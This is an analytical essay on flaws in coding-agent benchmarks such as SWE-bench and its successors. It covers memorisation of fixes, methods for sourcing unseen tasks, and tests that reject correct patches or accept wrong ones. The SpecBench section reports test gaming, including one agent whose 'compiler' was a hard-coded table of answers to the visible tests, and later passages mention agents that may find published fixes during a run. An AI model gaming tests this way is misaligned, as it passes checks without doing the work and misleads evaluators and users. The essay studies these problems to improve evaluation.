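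Asking models for code gives more specific evidence. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them from the bug report and the rest of the file. In Claude Opus 4's answers for Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the fixed code, compared with 18.2% for newer issues in the same repositories. In a second test, models received only the code just before each change. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be single, predictable lines. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the second test on new tasks, so it is unclear how many matches chance would produce.

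Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each bug report to the models a piece at a time and watch for details that the prompt had not yet supplied. Every model they tested gave such details for more than 65% of Verified tasks. For most of those tasks, the details could be file names or the general idea of the fix, which a good programmer might infer. Each model also produced parts of the actual patch or tests for at least 18% of Verified tasks, which is stronger evidence that it had seen the answers.

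### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a score depends on memory, which recall alone does not show, by removing the familiar cues. They reworded the bug reports, changed the order of definitions, rewrote code near the fault, and renamed the projects' files and code. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator between the agent and the repository converted the names in both directions so that the agent's commands still worked. The researchers also ran tests on the changes to the code itself to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

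| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2. The models apparently don't depend on the report's original wording.

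The disguise might lower scores just by making the code harder to follow, since `LedgerSuite` is a bad name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues therefore also disguised the 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This is the right control, but it is small because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its passes when the tasks were disguised. A similar loss among 19 would be four or five tasks, which could easily be chance.

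### OpenAI's 15-turn probe

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible, including the one that needed `edit_only`. Hidden requirements like this can unintentionally help detect models that have already seen the answers. A model can sometimes guess an unstated name, but 31 such passes are hard to explain by guessing.

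To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the model it was questioning, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's questions could reveal the solution, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

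One of these was django-11451, in which Django made a pointless database query when a login attempt came without a username. GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and part of the description, neither of which mentioned passwords. It named the right file and method and recalled that the fix returns early if either the username or the password is missing, so it had evidently seen the fix. OpenAI calls the answer the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check at the top of the method, while Django's developers put it after the lines that look for a username under another name, such as an email address. At the top, the check would turn away users who log in by email.

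The probe can find memorized content that a single fixed question would miss. OpenAI gave striking examples but did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled. It also did not describe a control run on tasks too new to be in the models' training data, which would have shown how often GPT-5 and the judges produce false positives. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

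Developers now mention memorisation in their own releases. Anthropic states in a footnote on its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without them. This is useful but limited, because the footnote does not give the number of flagged problems or describe the screens, and a lead over an earlier model from the same company could remain even if memorisation had raised both scores. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk on the row for SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes the accompanying note as "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Neither company put a corrected score in its note.

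### What a negative result proves

A negative result shows only that one procedure did not find contamination in one model. A test can miss memorized code because of a trivial difference. Ramos and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3.1 wrote the expected code with an extra line break, and their test for matching sequences counted it as a miss. Tests of verbatim recall also miss milder kinds of exposure, such as training on release notes that name a parameter.

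Small samples limit what a clean result can rule out. If the agent in the invented example had solved 60% of both the old and the new tasks, the confidence interval for the difference would still have run from about −11 to +11 points, so memory could have added 10 points to the old score unnoticed. If a probe finds no recall in 100 randomly chosen tasks, the true share of recalled tasks could still be as high as 3%, because a sample of 100 would miss a share that size about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The 3% limit applies only to recall that the probe can detect. An evaluator can make a negative result more convincing by first trying the probe on a model known to have trained on the answers.

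The result also goes out of date, because each new model has new training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 partly because its probe had found so little contamination there, but by April OpenAI's own launch table included the warning about memorisation. Testing on new or secret solutions gives better assurance than any probe, since a model cannot have trained on a solution that nobody had written or published when its training ended.

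## Finding tasks that models cannot have seen

Benchmark designers can collect maintainers' recent fixes to public code, use a company's private code, pay engineers to invent tasks, or alter existing tasks. Recent public fixes are cheap to collect, but later models can train on them. Tasks with secret solutions can stay useful for longer, but they cost more, and anyone who tests a commercial model on them reveals them to its provider.

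### New issues every month

The cloud computing company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, a leaderboard with a steady supply of new tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to bug reports in Python projects. Their automatic pipeline

1. keeps merged pull requests that resolve a single bug report, include tests and change 1 to 15 files (about 153,400 remained),
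2. has a language model read each project's installation instructions, write a setup recipe and correct it from the error messages,
3. runs the tests before and after the human fix, and keeps the task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test and the fix breaks none of the others,
4. has another model rate the clarity of the description, the difficulty of the task and the fairness of the tests.

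The setup step worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. About one in seven candidate tasks remained, 21,336 in total. The model's ratings are a weak substitute for human screening. The model agreed with human annotators about clarity in 79% of 413 trial cases, but 80% of those cases had the same label, so always giving that label would have been slightly more accurate. On the fairness of tests, it agreed in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label.

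*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 20 languages. It started with 29.5 million pull requests, of which only 805,598 had both tests and a linked bug report. Further filtering, setup and three repeat runs to remove unstable tests left 32,079 tasks. The setup agent cost about $1,900 in model fees, and building the containers took about 26,400 machine-hours, or less than one hour per remaining task. The tasks date from 2014 to 2025 and are meant for training models, so they are no use as unseen tests, but the project shows how cheap automatic collection has become.

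They also show why people still need to check the results. In a trial with a single judge model, the researchers' chosen prompt caught only about a tenth of the descriptions that human annotators had marked as unclear. The final pipeline uses three judges and rejects a task if any of them flags it, which should catch more. The researchers also had a model label the remaining faults. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts, but only 4% of similar tasks with a suspected fault.

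The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses a much smaller selection, with 294 tasks in 2025 and 860 by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The February 2026 batch has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. On the SWE-rebench site, Claude Opus 4.6 leads that batch with 65.3%, and nine other systems score at least 60%. With 57 tasks, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the batch can't rank those ten systems.

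The site marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This can happen within weeks. For example, the February batch includes results for a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026. Its training data probably ended well before February, but the release date alone is no longer enough to establish that. Results from different months are also hard to compare, because the tasks change and sometimes the rules do too. In February the operators removed a limit of 80 steps and began telling agents the names of some functions that the hidden tests call.

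Microsoft researchers built a similar pipeline for SWE-bench-Live, described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). They selected 2,609 popular Python repositories and looked for bug reports from January 2024 onward. Their setup agent, RepoLaunch, builds a separate container for each snapshot. It reads the project's instructions, chooses a base system, installs the software and tries to get the tests to pass. A second agent then checks the result. Old code often breaks with new libraries, so RepoLaunch limits the installer to versions that existed at the snapshot's date. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, with monthly updates planned. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that 68 expert annotators took about a year to produce 1,632 tasks for Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages.

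With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness solved 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live tasks and 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified tasks under the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and could have trained on many of the older fixes in SWE-bench-Live, yet its success rate was fairly level across fixes from early 2024 to early 2025. Memorizing individual fixes therefore seems to have helped little within SWE-bench-Live, and much of the gap with Verified may come from Verified's human screening. The agent did somewhat better in repositories that SWE-bench also uses (22.96%, against 18.89% elsewhere), but only 216 tasks came from those repositories and the difference could be due to chance.

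### Closing entries before the test exists

A contest can give a stronger guarantee by requiring entrants to submit their whole system before anyone collects the tasks. In December 2024, Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced the K Prize, which offers $1 million to the first open-source AI that scores above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. Entries for the first round closed on 12 March 2025, and the organisers then built the test entirely from GitHub issues raised after that date (*A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*).

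The first round of the K Prize had 616 teams, according to Konwinski (2025) in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000. The result does not measure the best agents of 2025, because the systems ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models and ruled out models that companies offer only over the internet.

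The K Prize's early deadline prevents tuning as well as contamination, because nobody could adjust anything after the tasks appeared. On a monthly leaderboard, a developer can study one batch and adjust the harness for the next. But the K Prize's results take a long time (Konwinski planned to announce the first winners three months after the deadline), and each test set gives this protection only once.

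### Private company code

SWE-Bench Pro uses both public and private code. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They expected the legal complications to keep AI developers from training on that code, but later reports of memorisation suggest that a licence is weak protection. Scale AI holds out another 858 tasks, but these come from 12 more open-source projects, so the fixes are public even though the list of chosen tasks is not. Only the 276 commercial tasks, from 18 startups, use code that the public cannot read.

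In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest scores in Scale AI's own tests on both the public tasks (61.5%) and the commercial tasks (51.5%), according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Contamination could explain the lower commercial score, but the commercial tasks may also be harder. Testing a model trained before the public fixes were published would help separate the two effects.

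Private code can also contain work that is rare in open-source projects. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in code that the company licensed from other businesses. One asks the agent to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some customers set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and others are exempt, so the agent has to learn the business's rules and work with simulated copies of the services the business uses. Each system tried every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its 80 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex in 33.8%, a difference of four successes. A set this small is useful for studying how agents fail at such work, but it can't rank systems whose scores are this close.

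### Tasks written for the benchmark

Engineers can create a task by inventing a change to a public project and never submitting it. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks across 91 open-source repositories and five languages. According to Epoch AI, a handwritten verifier for each task checks how the program behaves, without requiring a particular implementation.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the freelance engineering network Toptal, gives a fuller account of how to produce such tasks. A task author first submits a draft with the request, the exact version of the project and a grading plan. Once a reviewer approves the draft, the author builds the task and must write the reference solution without AI help. The bug can't already have a public fix. Before release, the reference solution must earn full marks, the unmodified project must earn none,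 and a senior engineer must check the task.

The final 100 tasks came from 17 of the 39 engineers who took part. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with 34 in SWE-rebench V2. The team compared its tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. Some tasks start from bug reports that are still open, so the team watches for fixes that the project's maintainers could publish later. The surrounding code is public in nearly every case, so a model may still have learned it in training.

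Tasks like these can become too easy before they leak. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four leading models all score about 72% on DeepSWE, within 0.9 points of one another. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit, the same four range from 32.5% to 67.3%, and even the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, earned full marks in only 26.6% of its runs. The comparison is not quite fair to DeepSWE, because of the partial credit and because the Toptal team chose its final tasks for being difficult for current models. But the comparison suggests that the useful life of a written task depends on how hard it is as well as how secret.

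### Altering old tasks

Altering an existing task takes less work than writing a new one but gives weaker protection against contamination. Renaming a project's files and functions, as Chen and colleagues did, prevents a model from reproducing a memorized patch word for word. But a model that has memorized Django's need for a missing-password check can still add that check under the new names.

Another method is to break working code until its tests fail and ask the agent to repair it. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks, many of them made this way. The original code is a correct answer to such a task, and it was already public, so a model trained on the project may solve the task just by reproducing the original function. Contamination is less likely when the tasks use private code, or functions that developers wrote after the model's training ended.

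Alterations can also change how hard a task is. Unfamiliar names may make code harder to follow, while a rewritten description may give away the answer. Badertdinov and colleagues used a model to write descriptions from pull requests for more than 120,000 extra training tasks, then checked the method on 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro. In 23.0% of cases, the new description revealed some detail of the solution missing from the original instructions, and in 2.4% it gave the solution away. A designer can detect such changes in difficulty by testing a model on the original and altered versions of tasks too new for it to have seen, as Chen and colleagues did.

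### Canary strings, encryption and retention terms

Because a canary string is random, a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. The string can reveal contamination as well as help developers filter test files out of training data. But filtering fails if a developer never looks for the string, or if somebody copies a task into a blog post and leaves the string out. If a task was taken from a project's public history, filtering also misses the original fix, because the project's own repository doesn't contain the string.

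An owner can also publish the tasks in an encrypted archive, which web crawlers can download but not read. The protection ends if anyone with the password uploads an unpacked copy. If the password is on a public page, an agent with internet access can open the archive itself. Neither encryption nor a canary string hides a fix that is already public.

Neither method protects a task while a model is working on it. The provider of a commercial model receives the task description, every file the agent opens and every change it makes. The hidden tests can stay on the evaluator's machines, but after a successful run the provider has a working solution. ExpertCrowd-SWE withholds 76 of its 100 tasks from the public, but seven models have attempted them, usually five times each. The requests to those models also passed through another company, HUD, whose platform ran the tests.

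Data-retention terms in a contract set how long a provider may keep the material evaluators send and whether it may train on it. Under the strictest terms, the provider deletes each request as soon as it has answered. Evaluators can rarely verify the deletion, and contracts may allow exceptions for investigating misuse or obeying a court order. The terms may also cover only one service, so an employee who pastes a private task into a personal chatbot account may lose the protection. If a model's weights can be downloaded, evaluators can avoid the problem by running it on their own computers.

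### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a team has $60,000 to build a benchmark and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. The hours and lifetimes below are invented. The margin of error assumes pass-or-fail grading, one run per task and a score near 50%.

| Source | Engineer time per accepted task | Tasks | Margin of error | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public issues | 4 hours | 150 | ±8 points | 6 months |
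| The team's own private code | 8 hours | 75 | ±11 points | 18 months |
| Written from scratch | 30 hours | 20 | ±22 points | 24 months |
| Altered old tasks | 3 hours | 200 | ±7 points | Doubtful from the start |

Computing costs hardly affect the choice. In the February results on SWE-rebench, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per task, so five runs on all 150 new issues would cost about $840. A contest like the K Prize is too expensive, because the $50,000 paid to its first winner would use up most of the budget.

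New public issues give the most usable tasks, but the team should not collect them all at once. At SWE-rebench's February rate, collecting 150 would take almost three months, and the whole set would go out of date at about the same time. Two batches of 75, six months apart, would cover a year with a margin of error of 11 points for each batch. Tasks from the team's own code would give the same margin for 18 months.

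Writing tasks from scratch seems to be the least efficient option, though more detailed grading can partly make up for the small number of tasks. With partial credit and five runs per task, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks was 4.7 points. With 20 similar tasks, it would be about 10.5 points (4.7 × √5), close to the margin for 75 pass-or-fail tasks, but the graders would take longer to write.

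If the team is choosing a coding agent for its own staff, it should use its own code, as long as the code has good tests and the company is willing to show it to the model providers. If the team wants to publish a benchmark that others can rerun, batches of new issues are better. Writing new tasks is worth the expense when the team wants to measure large changes that its own history and recent public fixes don't contain.

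## Writing descriptions and tests that accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones

Most repository tasks come with tests that a programmer wrote to confirm that their own bug fix worked. Those tests didn't need to allow for other solutions or catch mistakes the programmer hadn't made, so when a benchmark uses them to grade other patches, they can reject correct ones or accept wrong ones.

In the task django-16667, the tests can reject a correct solution. The bug report describes a date-selection widget that crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. Django's own fix returns the text "0-0-0", and the hidden test requires exactly that text, which the report never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a programmer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the widget already does for other invalid dates. The test would reject that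 fix even though it stops the crash.

### Correct work that fails

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

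About 49 of these had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing the fix. The task pylint-4551 is to make a diagram-drawing tool show Python's type hints. The human fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent gives its helper another name, or doesn't use one, the test file doesn't load and none of its tests can pass.

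About 26 others had wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't request. For example, sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. But the difficult tasks are what distinguish the top systems from one another, so faults in them distort a ranking most.

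Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models' answers were no. On 206 tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones.

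The flagged tasks might have a low pass rate because they are harder, not because their tests are unfair. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed. Since loosening a fair test also lets some wrong patches through, they forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks as a control, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case closely related to the reported one.

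The difference suggests that strict tests reject many correct patches. If every newly passing patch were counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. That is an upper limit, because a patch that passes a looser test may still be wrong. The evidence is also not fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was one of the two that had flagged them.

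### What the description has to state

Missing names are a common cause of unfair failures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string. SWE-Bench Pro tries to avoid this by adding a list of requirements and a list of interfaces (the functions and other named parts that the tests call).

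*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that a test of programming ability becomes partly a test of guesswork when the description omits the names that the tests use. But supplying them can give away part of the solution, since a name such as `get_annotation` also suggests how to organise the code. The study's declarations therefore give the form of an interface but omit what it does and how to write it. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) limits the supplied names to those that the reference patch adds or clearly changes and that the tests use directly.

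When a test fails because a name is missing, the agent may be at fault rather than the benchmark. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a program in stages, 236 of the 1,304 stage failures occurred because the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. The study attributes 228 of those to the agent, often because it had left out a required function or given it the wrong argument type. Before changing a task, a reviewer should check whether the missing name was already in the description or the existing code.

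Complete descriptions also make a benchmark less like ordinary use. *RealSWE* (2026) counted the kinds of information in a request, such as the steps that reproduce a bug or the software version. Real requests contained 1.4 kinds on average, while tasks in Verified and Pro contained 2.9. About 64% of the real requests stated only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark tasks. A benchmark with full specifications can measure how well agents implement a specification, but it provides little evidence of how they handle vague requests. Measuring that requires either tests that accept every sensible reading of the request or a way for the agent to ask questions.

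### Wrong work that passes

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of weak tests. It examined patches that had passed SWE-bench and found that some passed because the bug report contained the solution, and others because the tests were too weak to catch their mistakes. Weak tests were still a problem in the paper's new set of tasks, which had no leaked solutions.

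In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches that three systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's verifier runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. Running all the tests would by itself lower the systems' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

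They then had a language model write new tests to find where each patch behaved differently from the reference patch. These tests revealed differences for 260 patches, or 29.6%. One of these patches was for a geometry program that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent had disabled the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false alarm but also made the program accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The benchmark's tests did not try any imaginary coordinates.

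A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the bug reports did not make clear which behaviour was right. If the same share of all 260 is wrong, that is about 74 patches. Adding the 23 that only the full developer tests had caught gives about 97, or 11% of the passing patches. This would inflate the systems' scores by around 6.4 points. The true figure could be considerably higher if many of the undecided patches are wrong.

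*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to add tests, and checked by hand whenever a patch and the reference patch gave different results. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test used data with gaps in both inputs, so it accepted one agent's patch that gave an error when only one input had a gap.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. Some tasks are in both sets, so 36 different tasks were affected. On these tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 Verified patches that had passed the original tests, and 170 of 599 in Lite. The verifier also made errors when reading test results from the log, sometimes reading a line of explanation as the name of a test. Correcting both problems turned 345 passes into failures and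 changed the rank of 24% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

A more aggressive method, *SWE-ABS*, writes plausible but wrong patches and then adds tests that reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the added tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. Searching more thoroughly for gaps in the tests is likely to expose more wrong patches, but it also increases the risk of adding tests for requirements that aren't in the description.

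*TestJack* (2026) gives an example from a task that asked agents to add alerts to a monitoring program. A new test required the program to reset its count of successful checks before announcing a recovery. All seven audited runs announced the recovery correctly but failed because they left the count at 2. The task description didn't specify whether the count should be reset by then. *TestJack* calls a requirement ambiguous if the description omits it and most of the models that otherwise pass the task miss it. Adding tests for such requirements without also clarifying the description would replace the error of accepting wrong solutions with that of rejecting correct ones.

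### Testing features together

An agent that can see the tests can keep changing its program until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much passing those tests can overstate the program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. After the agent finishes, an average of 93 held-out tests check the features in combination.

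In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores, for instance, was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the experiment chose which version of the program to improve next. Large gaps were more common in large programs. On tasks whose reference program was shorter than 10,000 lines, the biggest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test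 and failed every held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of the runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though individual runs varied a great deal around that trend.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The label certainly fits one agent, whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the answers to the visible tests. But a database whose features fail when combined may just have a bug, and an honest programmer's work could show a gap too, because combinations are harder to get right. The results are better evidence that single-feature tests overstate how well a large program works. SWE-bench hides its tests, which prevents agents from tuning a program to them, but hidden tests also need to cover combinations if the description requires them.

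### How the errors affect a ranking

The two errors push a score in opposite directions, so an average score can be nearly right while many of the individual grades are wrong. Suppose that a share *q* of a system's patches are correct. If the verifier rejects a share *r* of the correct patches and accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones, then

pass rate = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

Suppose a verifier rejects 15% of correct patches (*r*) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (*a*). A system that is right on 60% of the tasks will score 59%, which looks accurate, but a system that is right on 75% will score only about 69%. The errors multiply every difference between systems by 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 0.65 here, so the real difference of 15 points shrinks to about 10. To detect the smaller difference as reliably, an evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many tasks (1/0.65²).

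This assumes that the verifier makes the same errors for every system. In practice, strict tests will wrongly reject fewer patches from a system that closely imitates the maintainers' style, and weak tests will wrongly accept more from one that writes careless patches. In Wang and colleagues' study, LearnByInteract scored 7.2 points higher than OpenHands, but excluding every patch that behaved differently from the reference reduced the lead to 2.2 points. Some of the excluded patches were correct, so 2.2 points isn't the true difference either, but much of the original lead depended on patches of doubtful quality.

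### A score above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by reading the code, running the tests and looking at failed attempts. A researcher made the final judgment, which left 200 tasks classed as broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken (34.1%). They did not review the other 445 tasks, so they could not find any faults the filter had missed there.

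The faults included strict tests, vague descriptions, misleading descriptions and weak tests. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault. The other 180 broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, may reject valid work. At least 36 of them must have accepted a patch, because the best reported score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, and a perfect programmer who failed all 180 would score only 75.4%.

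The simplest explanation is that agents can often still pass a broken task. A test may reject some correct solutions but accept the one most agents write, because agents follow the same conventions as the maintainers. The top Verified submissions passed nearly a third of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. An agent could also have memorized a detail missing from the description during training, or found the published fix during the run.

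The figure of 180 is uncertain too. The engineers could give a task several labels, so some of the 69 tasks with weak tests may also have overly strict ones, which would lower the apparent ceiling further. But some of the 180 may have descriptions that confuse human reviewers more than they hinder agents. The stricter counts from OpenAI's agents (27.4% broken, 4.1% mainly because of weak tests) raise the ceiling only to 76.7%, still below the top score.

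One invented breakdown that would produce 80.3% is:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 482 | 460 (95%) |
| Weak tests | 69 | 66 (96%) |
| May reject valid work | 180 | 61 (34%) |
| All | 731 | 587 (80.3%) |

A system with these results would be much better at sound tasks than its overall score suggests, and would also have passed some tasks it should have failed. Other breakdowns would give the same total, so readers cannot work out the score on sound tasks by adding percentages to the total or subtracting them from it. An evaluator who has audited the tasks should therefore publish separate scores for the sound and the doubtful ones.

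### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 first repaired 40 container images, the templates for the tasks' containers. An automated audit then flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised those until about 700 of the full set passed. Dan and colleagues then ran two new audits with AI agents, which together flagged 200 tasks, so passing the earlier audit had not guaranteed that a task was sound.

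In one of the new audits, an agent compared each description with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four systems attempted every task, and a model judged whether the system or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed. Some unfair requirements are hard to notice until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

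Twenty-three engineers checked every flag, working in programming languages they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, about two per task, and had to cite a particular line to support each decision. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged because the description supposedly gave away the solution. Automated audits seem to be worst at judging this fault. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 89 were removed, 68 were changed and 43 stayed as they were.

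A final review then changed another 340 tasks. In total, V2's developers repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which is how 480 of the original 731 came to need attention:

| Defect | Example | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the description omits | A scanner for Mac applications must report `Sample`, but the instructions lead to `Sample.app` | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | The description and the test give a function different types of input | 10 | 5 |
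| Description gives away the solution | The instructions point to the exact block of code to change | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | A new cache can store nothing and still pass | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the verifier or container | An unrelated failure in the same test file fails a correct patch | 228 | 19 |
| Other | | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **391** | **89** |

For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, for instance to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The repairs therefore don't show that two-thirds of the original tasks had unfair tests. Omissions and contradictions affected 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, which is fairly close to the quarter suggested by OpenAI's engineers, although the two teams classified the faults differently. The teams agree less about weak tests, which Dan and colleagues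 classed as the main defect in 34 tasks, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers did.

### Why the tests stayed fixed

When a description and a test disagreed, Dan and colleagues almost always kept the test and corrected the description. They required the description to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch produces it. For the application scanner, they added to the description that the program should remove the `.app` ending. All five systems they tried then solved the task, which no system had solved with the old wording.

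The engineers used the same rule to remove hints. One description had included an instruction to change the error-handling code around a particular decryption function. The new version gives only the error the application should report when decryption fails, so the agent has to find the right place in the code. The engineers removed any task with a test that depended on the internal design of the reference patch, because a fair description would have had to reveal the solution.

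Keeping the tests fixed prevents a designer from accidentally making a task easier, which can happen even when the test being loosened was unfair. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, the looser test accepted any absolute file path containing "pylint", so it would also have accepted a path to the wrong place. Corrections to the description are easier to check. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, write a solution from the revised description, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

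This blind check shows that one competent person could work out what the tests required, but another might make a different reasonable choice. It also doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong solution. It is unclear whether all the revisions were checked this way. The paper's abstract says that a second engineer tested every revised description, but the detailed account describes the procedure for the engineers' corrections and doesn't mention it for the 116 descriptions changed in the final review.

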